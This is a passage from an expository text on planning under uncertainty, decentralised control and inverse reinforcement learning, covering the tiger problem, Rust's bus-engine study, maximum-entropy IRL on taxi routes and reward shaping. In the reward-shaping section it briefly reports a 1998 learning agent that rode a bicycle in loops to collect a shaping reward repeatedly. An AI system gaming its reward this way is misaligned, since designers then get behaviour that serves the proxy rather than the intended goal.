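| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

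If the agent has only one action left, it should open a door when its belief b that the door is safe exceeds 0.9 and listen otherwise, because listening has a reward of −1 and the expected reward for opening, 110b − 100, is greater than −1 only above that point. If it has two actions left and no discounting, it should listen first, however sure it is. Opening a door first would reset the tiger's position, and the agent's best last action would then be to listen. Since it would listen either way, it should do so first, when the signal can inform its decision about opening a door.

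When the agent acts indefinitely and discounts future rewards, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, and then open the door where it has heard the tiger less often. An agent that starts each round at even odds can follow this policy by counting, without calculating probabilities.

### What a signal is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which a signal raises the expected return, before subtracting the penalty for obtaining it. If the agent had to open a door now, its expected return would be −45 with no signal and −6.5 with one signal, so the first signal is worth 38.5 and carries a penalty of 1.

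The second signal would be worth nothing if the agent had to open a door straight afterwards, because it could never give the agent a reason to prefer the other door. Information has value only if it could change what the agent does. The two signals agree with probability 0.745, and the agent then expects 6.7. Otherwise they cancel, leaving the agent indifferent between the doors and expecting −45. The average is −6.5, the same as before the second signal. In the real problem the second signal is valuable because the agent can keep listening if the two disagree. Listening until one side leads by two takes 2.7 signals on average, so a round earns about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0.

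Waiting for a lead of three earns more per round, about 5.2, and would be the better policy if the game ended with the first door and rewards were not discounted. But when rounds repeat, waiting for more signals delays the next round. Counting each signal and each opened door as a step, a lead of two earns 1.08 per step and a lead of three 0.98. The value of a signal therefore depends on what else the agent could do with its time.

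How long the agent should listen also depends on how reliable the signals are. If listening is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should wait for a lead of five. This takes about 15 signals on average, and the penalties for listening add up to more than the reward for opening the right door. The agent should still open a door eventually, because it can't leave the game and listening forever would be worse.

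The tiger problem separates listening from acting, but POMDPs don't require this separation. Most actions both change the world and reveal something about it, as when a robot discovers a dead end by driving into it. The Bellman equation for beliefs accounts for both effects, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate bonus for gathering information.

### A second player

In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers share one payoff but receive private signals about which door a victim is behind. The victim is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. Each signal is correct 80% of the time, and each rescuer must enter a door without talking to the other. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other door, and they receive a penalty if they enter different doors.

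A planner who saw both signals would send the rescuers to the same door and score 6 on average. If the penalty for splitting up is 2, the rescuers do nearly as well by each following their own signal, which scores 5.36 on average. If the penalty is 20, following the signals scores −0.4, and they do better to ignore the signals and agree on a door in advance, which scores 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but following them is the better strategy only if the penalty is less than 18.75.

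Suppose the first rescuer's signal is "left". Her belief that the victim is on the left is 0.8, and she can calculate a 68% chance that her partner's signal was also "left". But she can't calculate his belief, which is 0.8 or 0.2 depending on a signal she hasn't seen. For a single decision, she can average over the two cases. Over many steps, his actions depend on everything he has seen and done, and on what he expects her to do. His expectations depend on his beliefs about her history, including her beliefs about his history, and so on without end. Her belief about the victim's location is therefore not enough to predict what will happen, so she can't use it as the state in a Bellman equation.

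Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why the problem is harder with several players. A single agent can choose the best action for each belief separately, because its expected future reward from a given belief doesn't depend on the policy it used to get there. With several players, each one's expected reward depends on the policies the others have been following, so the players have to choose whole policies together.

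The general model is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. The team shares one hidden state and one reward function, but each player has its own actions and signals. A player's policy gives an action for every history of that player's own signals and actions. The players may agree on their policies beforehand, and they want the combination with the highest expected return. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, defined the model in this form and gave robot soccer and power grid control as examples.

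The idea existed before it had this name. Mahajan and Mannan trace it to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose *team theory* describes organisations in which the members have the same goal but different information. Their teams made decisions only once, as the rescuers do. Hans Witsenhausen later studied systems that change over time.

A team that changes one member's policy at a time can get stuck with a worse plan, like the two offices with the old software. If the penalty for splitting up is 20 and both rescuers follow their signals, switching one of them to a fixed door lowers the average score from −0.4 to −7. They can reach the plan that scores 0 only by switching together.

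### Private knowledge as a draw by chance

The rescuers know what their partner wants, though not what their partner has seen. In many games, players don't know what the others want either. In 1967 John Harsanyi proposed modeling such games with an opening chance move that draws a *type* for each player from a distribution everyone knows. Each player sees only their own type, which determines their payoffs and what they know. This turns uncertainty about the game into uncertainty about a hidden state, the other players' types.

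Garrido-Merchán describes a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The entrant is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and the incumbent firm can't tell which. If the incumbent fights, it loses 1 against a strong entrant and gains 2 against a weak one. If it accommodates, it gains 1 in either case. When both types enter, fighting yields an average of 0.6·(−1) + 0.4·2 = 0.2, which is less than 1, so the incumbent accommodates. A weak entrant benefits because the incumbent can't rule out that it is strong. If the probability of a strong entrant were below one third, the incumbent would do better to fight whenever both types entered.

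The same device works for a single agent that doesn't know its reward function. The modeller adds a parameter θ, which fixes the true reward function, to the state, so that the hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Chance draws θ once at the start, and θ never changes. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it by Bayes' rule, as it does with its belief about the tiger.

For example, suppose an agent has three pulls on two slot machines. The first pays 1 half the time. The second pays 1 with an unknown probability θ, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each machine has an expected payoff of 0.5 on a single pull, so an agent that always used the first would expect 1.5 in total. The best plan is to try the second machine first. If the agent wins, its estimate of θ rises to 2/3 and it stays with that machine. If it loses, it switches to the first. This plan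 has an expected total of 1.67, and the extra 0.17 is the value of what the agent learns.

Here the agent learns about θ from its own rewards. If it can't see them, it needs other evidence, such as the behaviour of a person who knows θ. If that person is a second player with the same payoff, the model is an assistance game.

### The price of not seeing the state

In a 1987 paper, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that solving MDPs is P-complete and that solving POMDPs over a finite horizon is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of P and NP, and most theorists believe it is larger than both.

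Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. A two-step plan for the tiger problem consists of a first action and a second action for each of the two signals, so there are 3³ = 27 plans. With four steps there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. The value of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief, so the best plan for a given belief is the one whose line is highest there. Most plans are never the highest. Of the 27 two-step plans, only five are best for at least one belief. Exact algorithms find these plans and discard the others, but in 1998 even the one that Kaelbling and colleagues devised became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 signals.

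Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is *NEXP-complete* when there are two or more agents and the horizon is shorter than the number of states. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Here the proof is a set of policies, which may be exponentially long. Unlike the result for one agent, this one proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, because P and NEXP are known to be different.

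The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The board is a huge square grid, whose size takes only a few binary digits to write down, and the rules specify which tiles may be neighbours. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a task for two players who can't communicate. Each player receives the address of a randomly chosen cell and names a tile for it. The players lose points if they name different tiles for the same cell or incompatible tiles for neighbouring cells. Neither knows the other's address, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. A single agent who saw both addresses would need only two compatible answers.

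The model can't keep both addresses in its state because that would require exponentially many states, so the players have to repeat their addresses bit by bit afterwards. The process checks one bit from each player without the players knowing which. The result holds even if the two players' signals together always reveal the state.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 2003 that over an infinite horizon the problem is *undecidable* even for one agent: no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves a given value. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, even approximating the best value is undecidable. With discounting, the agent can get as close as it likes to the best value by planning far enough ahead.

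These are worst cases, and extra structure can make a problem much easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of decentralised problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P, including some in which one player's actions don't affect what happens to another.

### The coordinator

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to turn a team's problem back into a problem for one agent. The method uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only the information that all the players share. Because a good action depends on private signals, the coordinator chooses a *prescription* for each player instead of an action. A prescription is a rule that gives an action for each thing the player might privately know. In the rescue problem, it might be "follow your signal" or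 "go left whatever you hear".

Suppose two players see a shared signal and each also sees a private one. Each signal has two values, and each player has two actions. A player can see four combinations of signals and so has 2⁴ = 16 policies, which makes 256 pairs of policies. The coordinator can handle each value of the shared signal separately. For each value, each player has four prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator needs to compare only 32 pairs in total.

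The team doesn't need a real coordinator. Each player knows everything the coordinator would know, so each can work out all the prescriptions and follow their own. A coordinator could also prescribe any policies the players might adopt, so the team's problem and the coordinator's problem have the same best value.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state is the state of the world plus the players' private information, and its actions are combinations of prescriptions. Its belief depends only on shared information and past prescriptions, so every player calculates the same one and avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. The first rescuer still doesn't know what her partner heard, but she knows the rule that turns his signal into an action. The method requires that the team never forget shared information, because otherwise the coordinator could no longer update its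 belief step by step.

If the players share all their signals at every step, they have no private knowledge, prescriptions are just actions, and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. If they share nothing, the coordinator receives no signals and has to plan every prescription in advance. If they share only some signals, the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the amount of private information. For example, if three players each have four actions and eight possible private signals, each player has 4⁸ = 65,536 prescriptions, which makes about 280 trillion combinations for a single step. Since Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-hard, no version of the reduction can avoid this kind of growth in general.

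Researchers have tried using neural networks to choose the prescriptions. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* describes an earlier system, BAD, which played well in the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. But BAD's approximations were so rough that it struggled with games small enough to solve by brute force. The newer method, CAPI, gives up some of BAD's ability to handle large games in order to find the best joint policy more reliably in small and medium-sized ones.

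## Inferring rewards from choices: a bus garage and taxi drivers

The methods so far start with a reward function and produce a policy. In the *inverse problem*, an observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, watches someone act, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. For example, an observer who sees the translator take every tired day off can conclude that she values being rested the next day more than a tired day's pay.

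The control theorist Rudolf Kalman usually gets credit for posing this problem. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), he took a fixed rule for controlling a machine and looked for all the cost functions that would make the rule optimal. A year earlier, Bellman and Kalaba, in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), had posed the same question for dynamic programming and answered it in some simple cases.

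A small example shows the kind of answer Kalman wanted. Suppose a machine drifts away from its target at a rate equal to its deviation x, and a controller pushes back with a force of kx. At each moment the cost is qx² for being off target plus the square of the force. A designer who knows q should choose the positive k for which k² − 2k = q. An observer who knows k can use the same equation to infer q. If k = 3, the controller acts as if q were 3. If k = 1.5, the controller still brings the machine back to its target, but q would have to be −0.75, which would reward being off target, so no sensible cost of this form explains the controller. For linear systems with one control variable, Kalman's main theorem gives a test for whether a stable control rule is optimal for some quadratic cost.

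### Harold Zurcher's buses

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep its engine or put in a rebuilt one. A replacement cost thousands of dollars, but an old engine cost more to run and could break down with passengers on board. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) tried to work out from Zurcher's decisions how he weighed these costs.

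Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted his model to 104 of them, which gave 8,156 monthly observations and 60 engine replacements.

The state in Rust's MDP is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. If Zurcher keeps the engine, he pays an operating cost that depends on the mileage, and the mileage then rises by zero, one or two steps. If he replaces it, he pays the replacement cost and the mileage starts again from zero. The operating cost covers fuel, maintenance and the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down. Rust had no records of this cost. In his preferred version, it rises in a straight line with mileage, which leaves two unknowns, the replacement cost and the slope of the line.

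The best policy for this MDP is to replace every engine when it reaches a threshold mileage. But Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, and no single threshold produces that spread, whatever the costs.

Rust's solution was to add something to the state that Zurcher could see and Rust could not. Each month, each action has a random *shock* added to its reward. A bad shock for keeping the engine might be a failed component, and a bad shock for replacing it might be a garage with no free service bay. Let Q(x,a) be the expected return from action a at mileage x, leaving out the current shock. Zurcher takes the action for which Q plus the shock is higher. Rust assumed that the shocks were independent draws from an *extreme value distribution*, a lopsided bell curve, because the probability of each action then has a simple form:

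P(a|x) = exp Q(x,a) / Σ exp Q(x,a'),

where the sum runs over both actions. This is the *logit* formula. If the two actions have equal Q, Zurcher chooses each half the time. If one is ahead by 1, he chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 3, 95% of the time.

The shocks also change the Bellman equation, because Zurcher knows that he will see next month's shocks before he has to act. The expected value of the better action turns out to be the logarithm of the sum in the formula above, so

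Q(x,a) = R(x,a) + γ Σ P(x'|x,a) V(x'), with V(x) = log Σ exp Q(x,a).

The logarithm replaces the maximum. If both actions have a Q of 0, V is 0.69 rather than 0, because Zurcher can pick whichever action has the better shock that month. Rust proved that the update is still a contraction, so there is exactly one solution for any given costs.

For given costs, the model therefore assigns a probability to everything in the records. This is the *likelihood*, a product over all buses and months of

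P(aₜ|xₜ) · P(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁).

Rust looked for the costs that maximize the likelihood of the data. An inner loop solves the Bellman equation for a trial pair of costs, and an outer loop adjusts the costs to raise the likelihood. Each evaluation with all the data took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

### The estimated costs

Choices only determine the costs relative to the size of the shocks. If every cost and every shock doubled, Zurcher would do exactly the same things. Rust knew from Zurcher what a replacement actually cost, however, and used that figure to convert the estimates into dollars. These are the results with γ fixed at 0.9999 a month:

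| | Newer buses (1979–83) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated cost of a replacement, in shock units | 11.73 | 10.08 |
| Estimated rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |

The $3.75 figure is Rust's own, although his published estimates imply about $3.91. At $3.75, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs $225 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine.

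Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than in the 1975 buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. Rust concluded from his estimates that Zurcher thought the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast. That is plausible, but Rust inferred the faster rise from the same early replacements it is meant to explain, and he had no maintenance bills to check it against. The shocks are also large enough that the month of a replacement depended mostly on factors other than mileage. One shock unit is about $810 for the newer buses, which gives each shock a standard deviation of over $1,000.

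Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. With γ = 0, the model describes a manager who replaces an engine only when this month's savings justify it. This version fitted the pooled data worse, by a margin that chance would produce about four times in 10,000. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found a small error in how Rust's program rounded mileages in replacement months, but correcting it hardly changed the result.

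But the test depends on assuming that operating costs rise in a straight line with mileage. Rust also fitted a version with a separate operating cost for each of the 90 mileage steps, and in that version the short-sighted and far-sighted models fitted exactly equally well. The short-sighted model is still less plausible because the costs it implies are hard to believe. For the newer buses, Rust's estimates with γ = 0 imply that monthly running costs rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles, which adds up to more than $7,500 a month at 300,000 miles. Zurcher told Rust that these costs rose very slowly. When Rust asked him which curve best described his own behaviour, he chose the ones in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8%, whereas in the short-sighted model for the 1975 buses it climbs past 20%.

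Rust also assumed that, given the mileage, each month's shocks were independent of the previous month's. His own test rejected this assumption for the newer buses but not for the 1975 ones. The rejection is plausible, since a mechanic's worry about a particular engine probably lasts more than a month.

Rust estimated the costs, rather than just recording how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage, because the costs allow predictions about situations that never came up. Engine prices had barely changed in ten years, so the records alone contain almost no evidence about what Zurcher would do if prices doubled. With estimated costs, one can change the price in the model and solve it again. These predictions are only as good as the assumption that Zurcher optimises, and Rust later became more doubtful about such assumptions. In *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* he found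 little evidence that people and firms optimise perfectly, and added that preferences are hard to estimate when people's beliefs about the world may be wrong.

### The inequality for an optimal policy

AI researchers took up the problem later, and their first models left out the shocks. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. They began by describing every reward function for which a given policy π is optimal.

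Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write R for the list of rewards, one per state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and P_a the table when it takes action a everywhere. The values of π satisfy V = R + γP_π V, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action looks better one step ahead. Since the current reward is the same for every action, it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is that P_π V must be at least P_a V in every state. Substituting for V gives

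(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. Every policy is then optimal, because no action earns the agent more reward than another. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

Take a corridor of three cells in which a walker always steps right and, once in the right-hand cell, stays there. Steps always succeed, the alternative is to step left, and γ = 0.9. Call the rewards of the cells r₁, r₂ and r₃ from left to right. The inequalities reduce to two:

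r₃ ≥ r₂ and 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃ ≥ r₁.

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy them, and so do 0, −5 and 1. With the second set, the walker accepts a penalty in the middle cell to reach the end.

Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by looking for rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. They capped the size of the rewards, since otherwise the margin could grow without limit, and subtracted a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours explanations with few non-zero rewards. In the corridor, the total margin over all three cells is 3.8r₃ − 1.8r₂ − 2r₁. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the best values for r₁, r₂ and r₃ are −1, −1 and 1. With λ = 3 they are 0, 0 and 1, which matches how most people would describe the walker's goal. With λ = 4 they are all zero. The walker's behaviour gives no reason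 to prefer one value of λ over another, although it is reasonable to want a simple explanation.

All this assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and that the policy is exactly optimal. Zurcher's records meet neither condition. If he kept one engine and replaced another at the same mileage, both actions would have to be optimal.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the choice between rewards by giving up on finding the true one. They wanted a machine that performs as well as an expert, for instance at driving, where it is hard to write down how speed should trade off against safety. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as speed or distance from the car in front:

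R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

A policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. The weights θ are unknown, but if the machine's totals equal the expert's, their expected returns are equal too, whatever the weights are. An approximate match is also enough, because when the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, the gap in return can't exceed the distance between the two lists of totals.

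Suresh sets out the algorithm in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts a list with one policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. When no weights give the expert a noticeable lead, some random mixture of the listed policies has nearly the expert's totals.

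Matching totals can still produce strange behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that trip until it reached both totals.

### Maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), the same researchers dealt with this by choosing the probability distribution over paths with the highest *entropy* among those that match the observed totals. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) over all paths ζ, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The highest-entropy distribution favours some paths over others only as far as the observed totals require.

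The form of the distribution follows from a standard calculation. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of path ζ. To maximise the entropy subject to the constraints, introduce a multiplier θₖ for each feature and a multiplier c for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + c = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

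where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers play the part of the reward weights: θ·f(ζ) is the total reward of the path, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with it.

Suppose there are three routes to the airport, two of them by interstate, and a driver takes the interstate on 70% of trips. Any split of that 70% between the two interstate routes would match the driver's observed interstate use. Maximum entropy splits it evenly, so each interstate route gets 35% and the local route gets the remaining 30%. The weight on using the interstate is then log(35/30), or about 0.15. It is small because a driver choosing randomly among the three routes would already take the interstate on two-thirds of trips.

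With more features, a computer finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to make the observed paths more likely. The slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the observed total of its feature minus the expected total under the current weights. If drivers use more interstate than the current weights predict, the weight on interstate goes up. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no local peaks below its highest one, so the search can't get stuck on worse weights.

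### Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modeled the road network as a deterministic MDP, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. Each trip had its own destination, but the weights were the same for all trips. The 22 features counted the miles on roads of each type, speed category and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

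The traces yielded about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy, the researchers fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted the route from a trip's start and end. The simplest baseline picked the fastest route according to road speeds. *Maximum margin planning* fits weights so that the drivers' routes score better than the alternatives by a margin. In the action-based model, the driver makes a separate noisy choice at every junction.

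| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, cheapest route under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, and the differences were statistically significant, but it beat the action-based model by only one to three percentage points. The action-based model had already achieved most of the improvement over the fastest route. On nearly half the trips, even the best model got more than a tenth of the distance wrong.

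Some of that error was unavoidable, because the model used one set of weights for 25 drivers at all hours. Ziebart and colleagues also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice depending on the situation. A single reward fitted to such a group would be an average that might not describe any of its members.

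The fitted weights can also be used to estimate where a driver is going from the first part of a trip. Starting west is a very inefficient route to an eastern destination, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of every destination in the east. As with Zurcher's engine prices, this works even for trips that nobody in the data had made, which would be impossible using only a record of past turns at each junction.

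### Noisy rationality

The action-based model in the taxi study is the usual way to describe a *noisily rational* person, one who tends to choose good actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a')).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. For the translator on a tired day, resting is worth 62.1 and working 59.9. With β = 1 she rests 90% of the time, and with β = 0.1 only 55%. On a rested day the gap in value is larger, and with β = 1 she makes the wrong choice only once in a thousand such days. The model's central assumption is that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more value.

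An observer can use this formula with Bayes' rule to update beliefs about a reward. Suppose the observer thinks the translator is equally likely to earn 4 or 8 for working a day when tired, and then sees her do so. If β = 1, she works on tired days 10% of the time when the pay is 4 and 99% of the time when it is 8, so the probability that the pay is 8 rises from 50% to 91%. If β = 0.1, it rises only to 58%. An observer who overestimates how rational someone is will therefore be much too confident in their conclusions.

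The formula is Rust's logit with β written explicitly. Rust in effect set β to 1 by measuring costs in units of the shocks, then used the dollar price of an engine to work out how much a unit was worth. Without such a price, β and the scale of the rewards can't be determined separately, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Rust and the AI researchers interpret the formula differently, however. In Rust's model Zurcher makes no mistakes, and his choices look random only because Rust can't see everything that Zurcher sees. Rust considered adding random errors to an optimal rule but rejected the idea as inconsistent, because Zurcher would then be both optimising and randomly failing to optimise. In the AI researchers' noisily rational model, the randomness is error. Choices alone can't settle which interpretation is right, but the difference matters to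 anyone who wants to help. If Zurcher replaces an engine unusually early, someone using Rust's model would have reason to think he knows something about that bus, while someone using the noisily rational model would have reason to stop him.

The models also differ in how they calculate future value. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. In the taxi study's action-based model, the driver compares only the best route after each first road. The two first roads tie, so the lone route has a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Rust's recursion does the same, because a road that leads to two good routes has a higher V than a road that leads to one.

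The agreement between Rust's logit and maximum entropy is exact when actions have certain outcomes and γ = 1. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from state s to the destination. The paths that begin with action a contribute exp(R(s,a))·Z(s') to this sum, where s' is the state that a leads to. Writing V(s) = log Z(s) turns the sum into

V(s) = log Σ exp[ R(s,a) + V(s') ],

which is Rust's Bellman equation without discounting. The probability of taking action a is its share of Z(s), which is Rust's logit formula. Ziebart and colleagues started from entropy and Rust from hidden shocks, and they arrived at the same model 21 years apart.

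Rust's method and the 2008 method differ again when outcomes are random. To keep the calculation manageable, the 2008 method assumes that random outcomes have little effect on behaviour. In effect, it replaces the average of V over next states with the logarithm of the average of exp V. If a road is clear half the time (V = 0) and blocked half the time (V = −10), Rust's method gives it a value of −5, while the 2008 method gives about −0.7, almost as if the driver could choose to find it clear. In 2010 Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey corrected this with a version called *maximum causal entropy*, which uses the ordinary average, as Rust does.

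### Recent work

Economists call this family of models *dynamic discrete choice*. For years the two fields developed it mostly separately, but more recent work treats their models as one. In 2025 Enoch Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain presented a single method for dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It fits the reward by gradient steps, can use a neural network in place of Rust's linear function, and doesn't need a separate estimate of the transition probabilities. The software package econirl (2026) runs estimators on the same simulated version of Zurcher's problem, with 500 buses observed for 80 periods each. The simulation uses known costs, so users can check how close each estimator comes to them. That check wasn't possible for Zurcher or the taxi drivers, because their true rewards were unknown.

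The logit formula now has a much larger use outside both fields. Developers of language models use its two-option form to fit reward models to people's choices between pairs of answers.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, use a fixed collection of demonstrations to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, rather than picking one. For the walker in the corridor, that set is every triple of rewards that satisfies the two inequalities, including the triple in which all three rewards are zero.

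## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

An observer can rule out the all-zero reward for the walker in the corridor by assuming that the walker wants something. Many other rewards remain, and the observer cannot tell some of them apart even with unlimited observation, because they lead to exactly the same behaviour.

### Reward shaping

The best-understood ambiguity comes from *reward shaping*, a technique for speeding up learning. An agent rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. These extra rewards can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its shaping reward had seemed reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop and collected the extra reward repeatedly.

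Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. Over time, the additions to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and its first part vanishes as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best and riding in loops earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some MDP.

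Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values based on the potentials. Shaping thus amounts to giving the learner a first guess at how good each state is.

Shaping helps a designer but makes it harder for an observer to infer the reward function from behaviour. Suppose the translator has γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 when she is rested and 0 when she is tired. A day off when tired leaves her rested, so shaping adds 0.9·10 − 0 = 9 to its reward. The table gives the average reward for each action.

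| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Work | 10 | 4.5 |
| Rested | Rest | 0 | −1 |
| Tired | Work | 4 | 4 |
| Tired | Rest | 0 | 9 |

The best values change from 69.0 and 62.1 to 59.0 and 62.1, but under both rewards she should work when rested and rest when tired. Her reason for resting differs, because under the first reward she takes a day off so that she can earn more later, while under the second she enjoys a day off when tired more than a tired day's pay.

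### Using the reward in a different world

Suppose noisy building work starts next door, so that a tired translator stays tired whether she works or not. Under the original reward she should work every day, for a reward of 4 a day, but under the shaped reward in the table she should take every day off. If her actual reward were the original one, a machine that had inferred the shaped reward and managed her diary would keep her at home earning nothing.

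This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every MDP. The table lists rewards by state and action, so it has the old transition probabilities built in. If the machine had stored the potentials instead, it would have recalculated the addition for a day off that leaves her tired, got zero, and recommended work.

But rewards that depend on the next state have a further ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that reward can move between the possible next states as long as the average stays the same. A reward of 10 for working while rested is equivalent to 20 if she wakes up rested the next day and 0 if she wakes up tired. The reward for a move that never happens can be anything. Before the building work, a day off never left her tired, so a reward of 1,000 for that outcome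 would still have fitted her behaviour.

They proved that this freedom has no limit wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For any average reward we choose under the new probabilities, some reward function gives that average and still fits the old behaviour. Fixing the old and new averages gives two independent linear equations in the rewards for individual next states, so both can hold at once. The result doesn't apply to an observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, but that observer still can't tell the two translators apart.

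Skalse and colleagues also worked out which changes to the reward each kind of evidence could never detect, even with unlimited data.

| Evidence | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Choice probabilities of a noisily rational person | Shaping, and moving reward between next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to moves that can't be reached |
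| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Changes to impossible moves |

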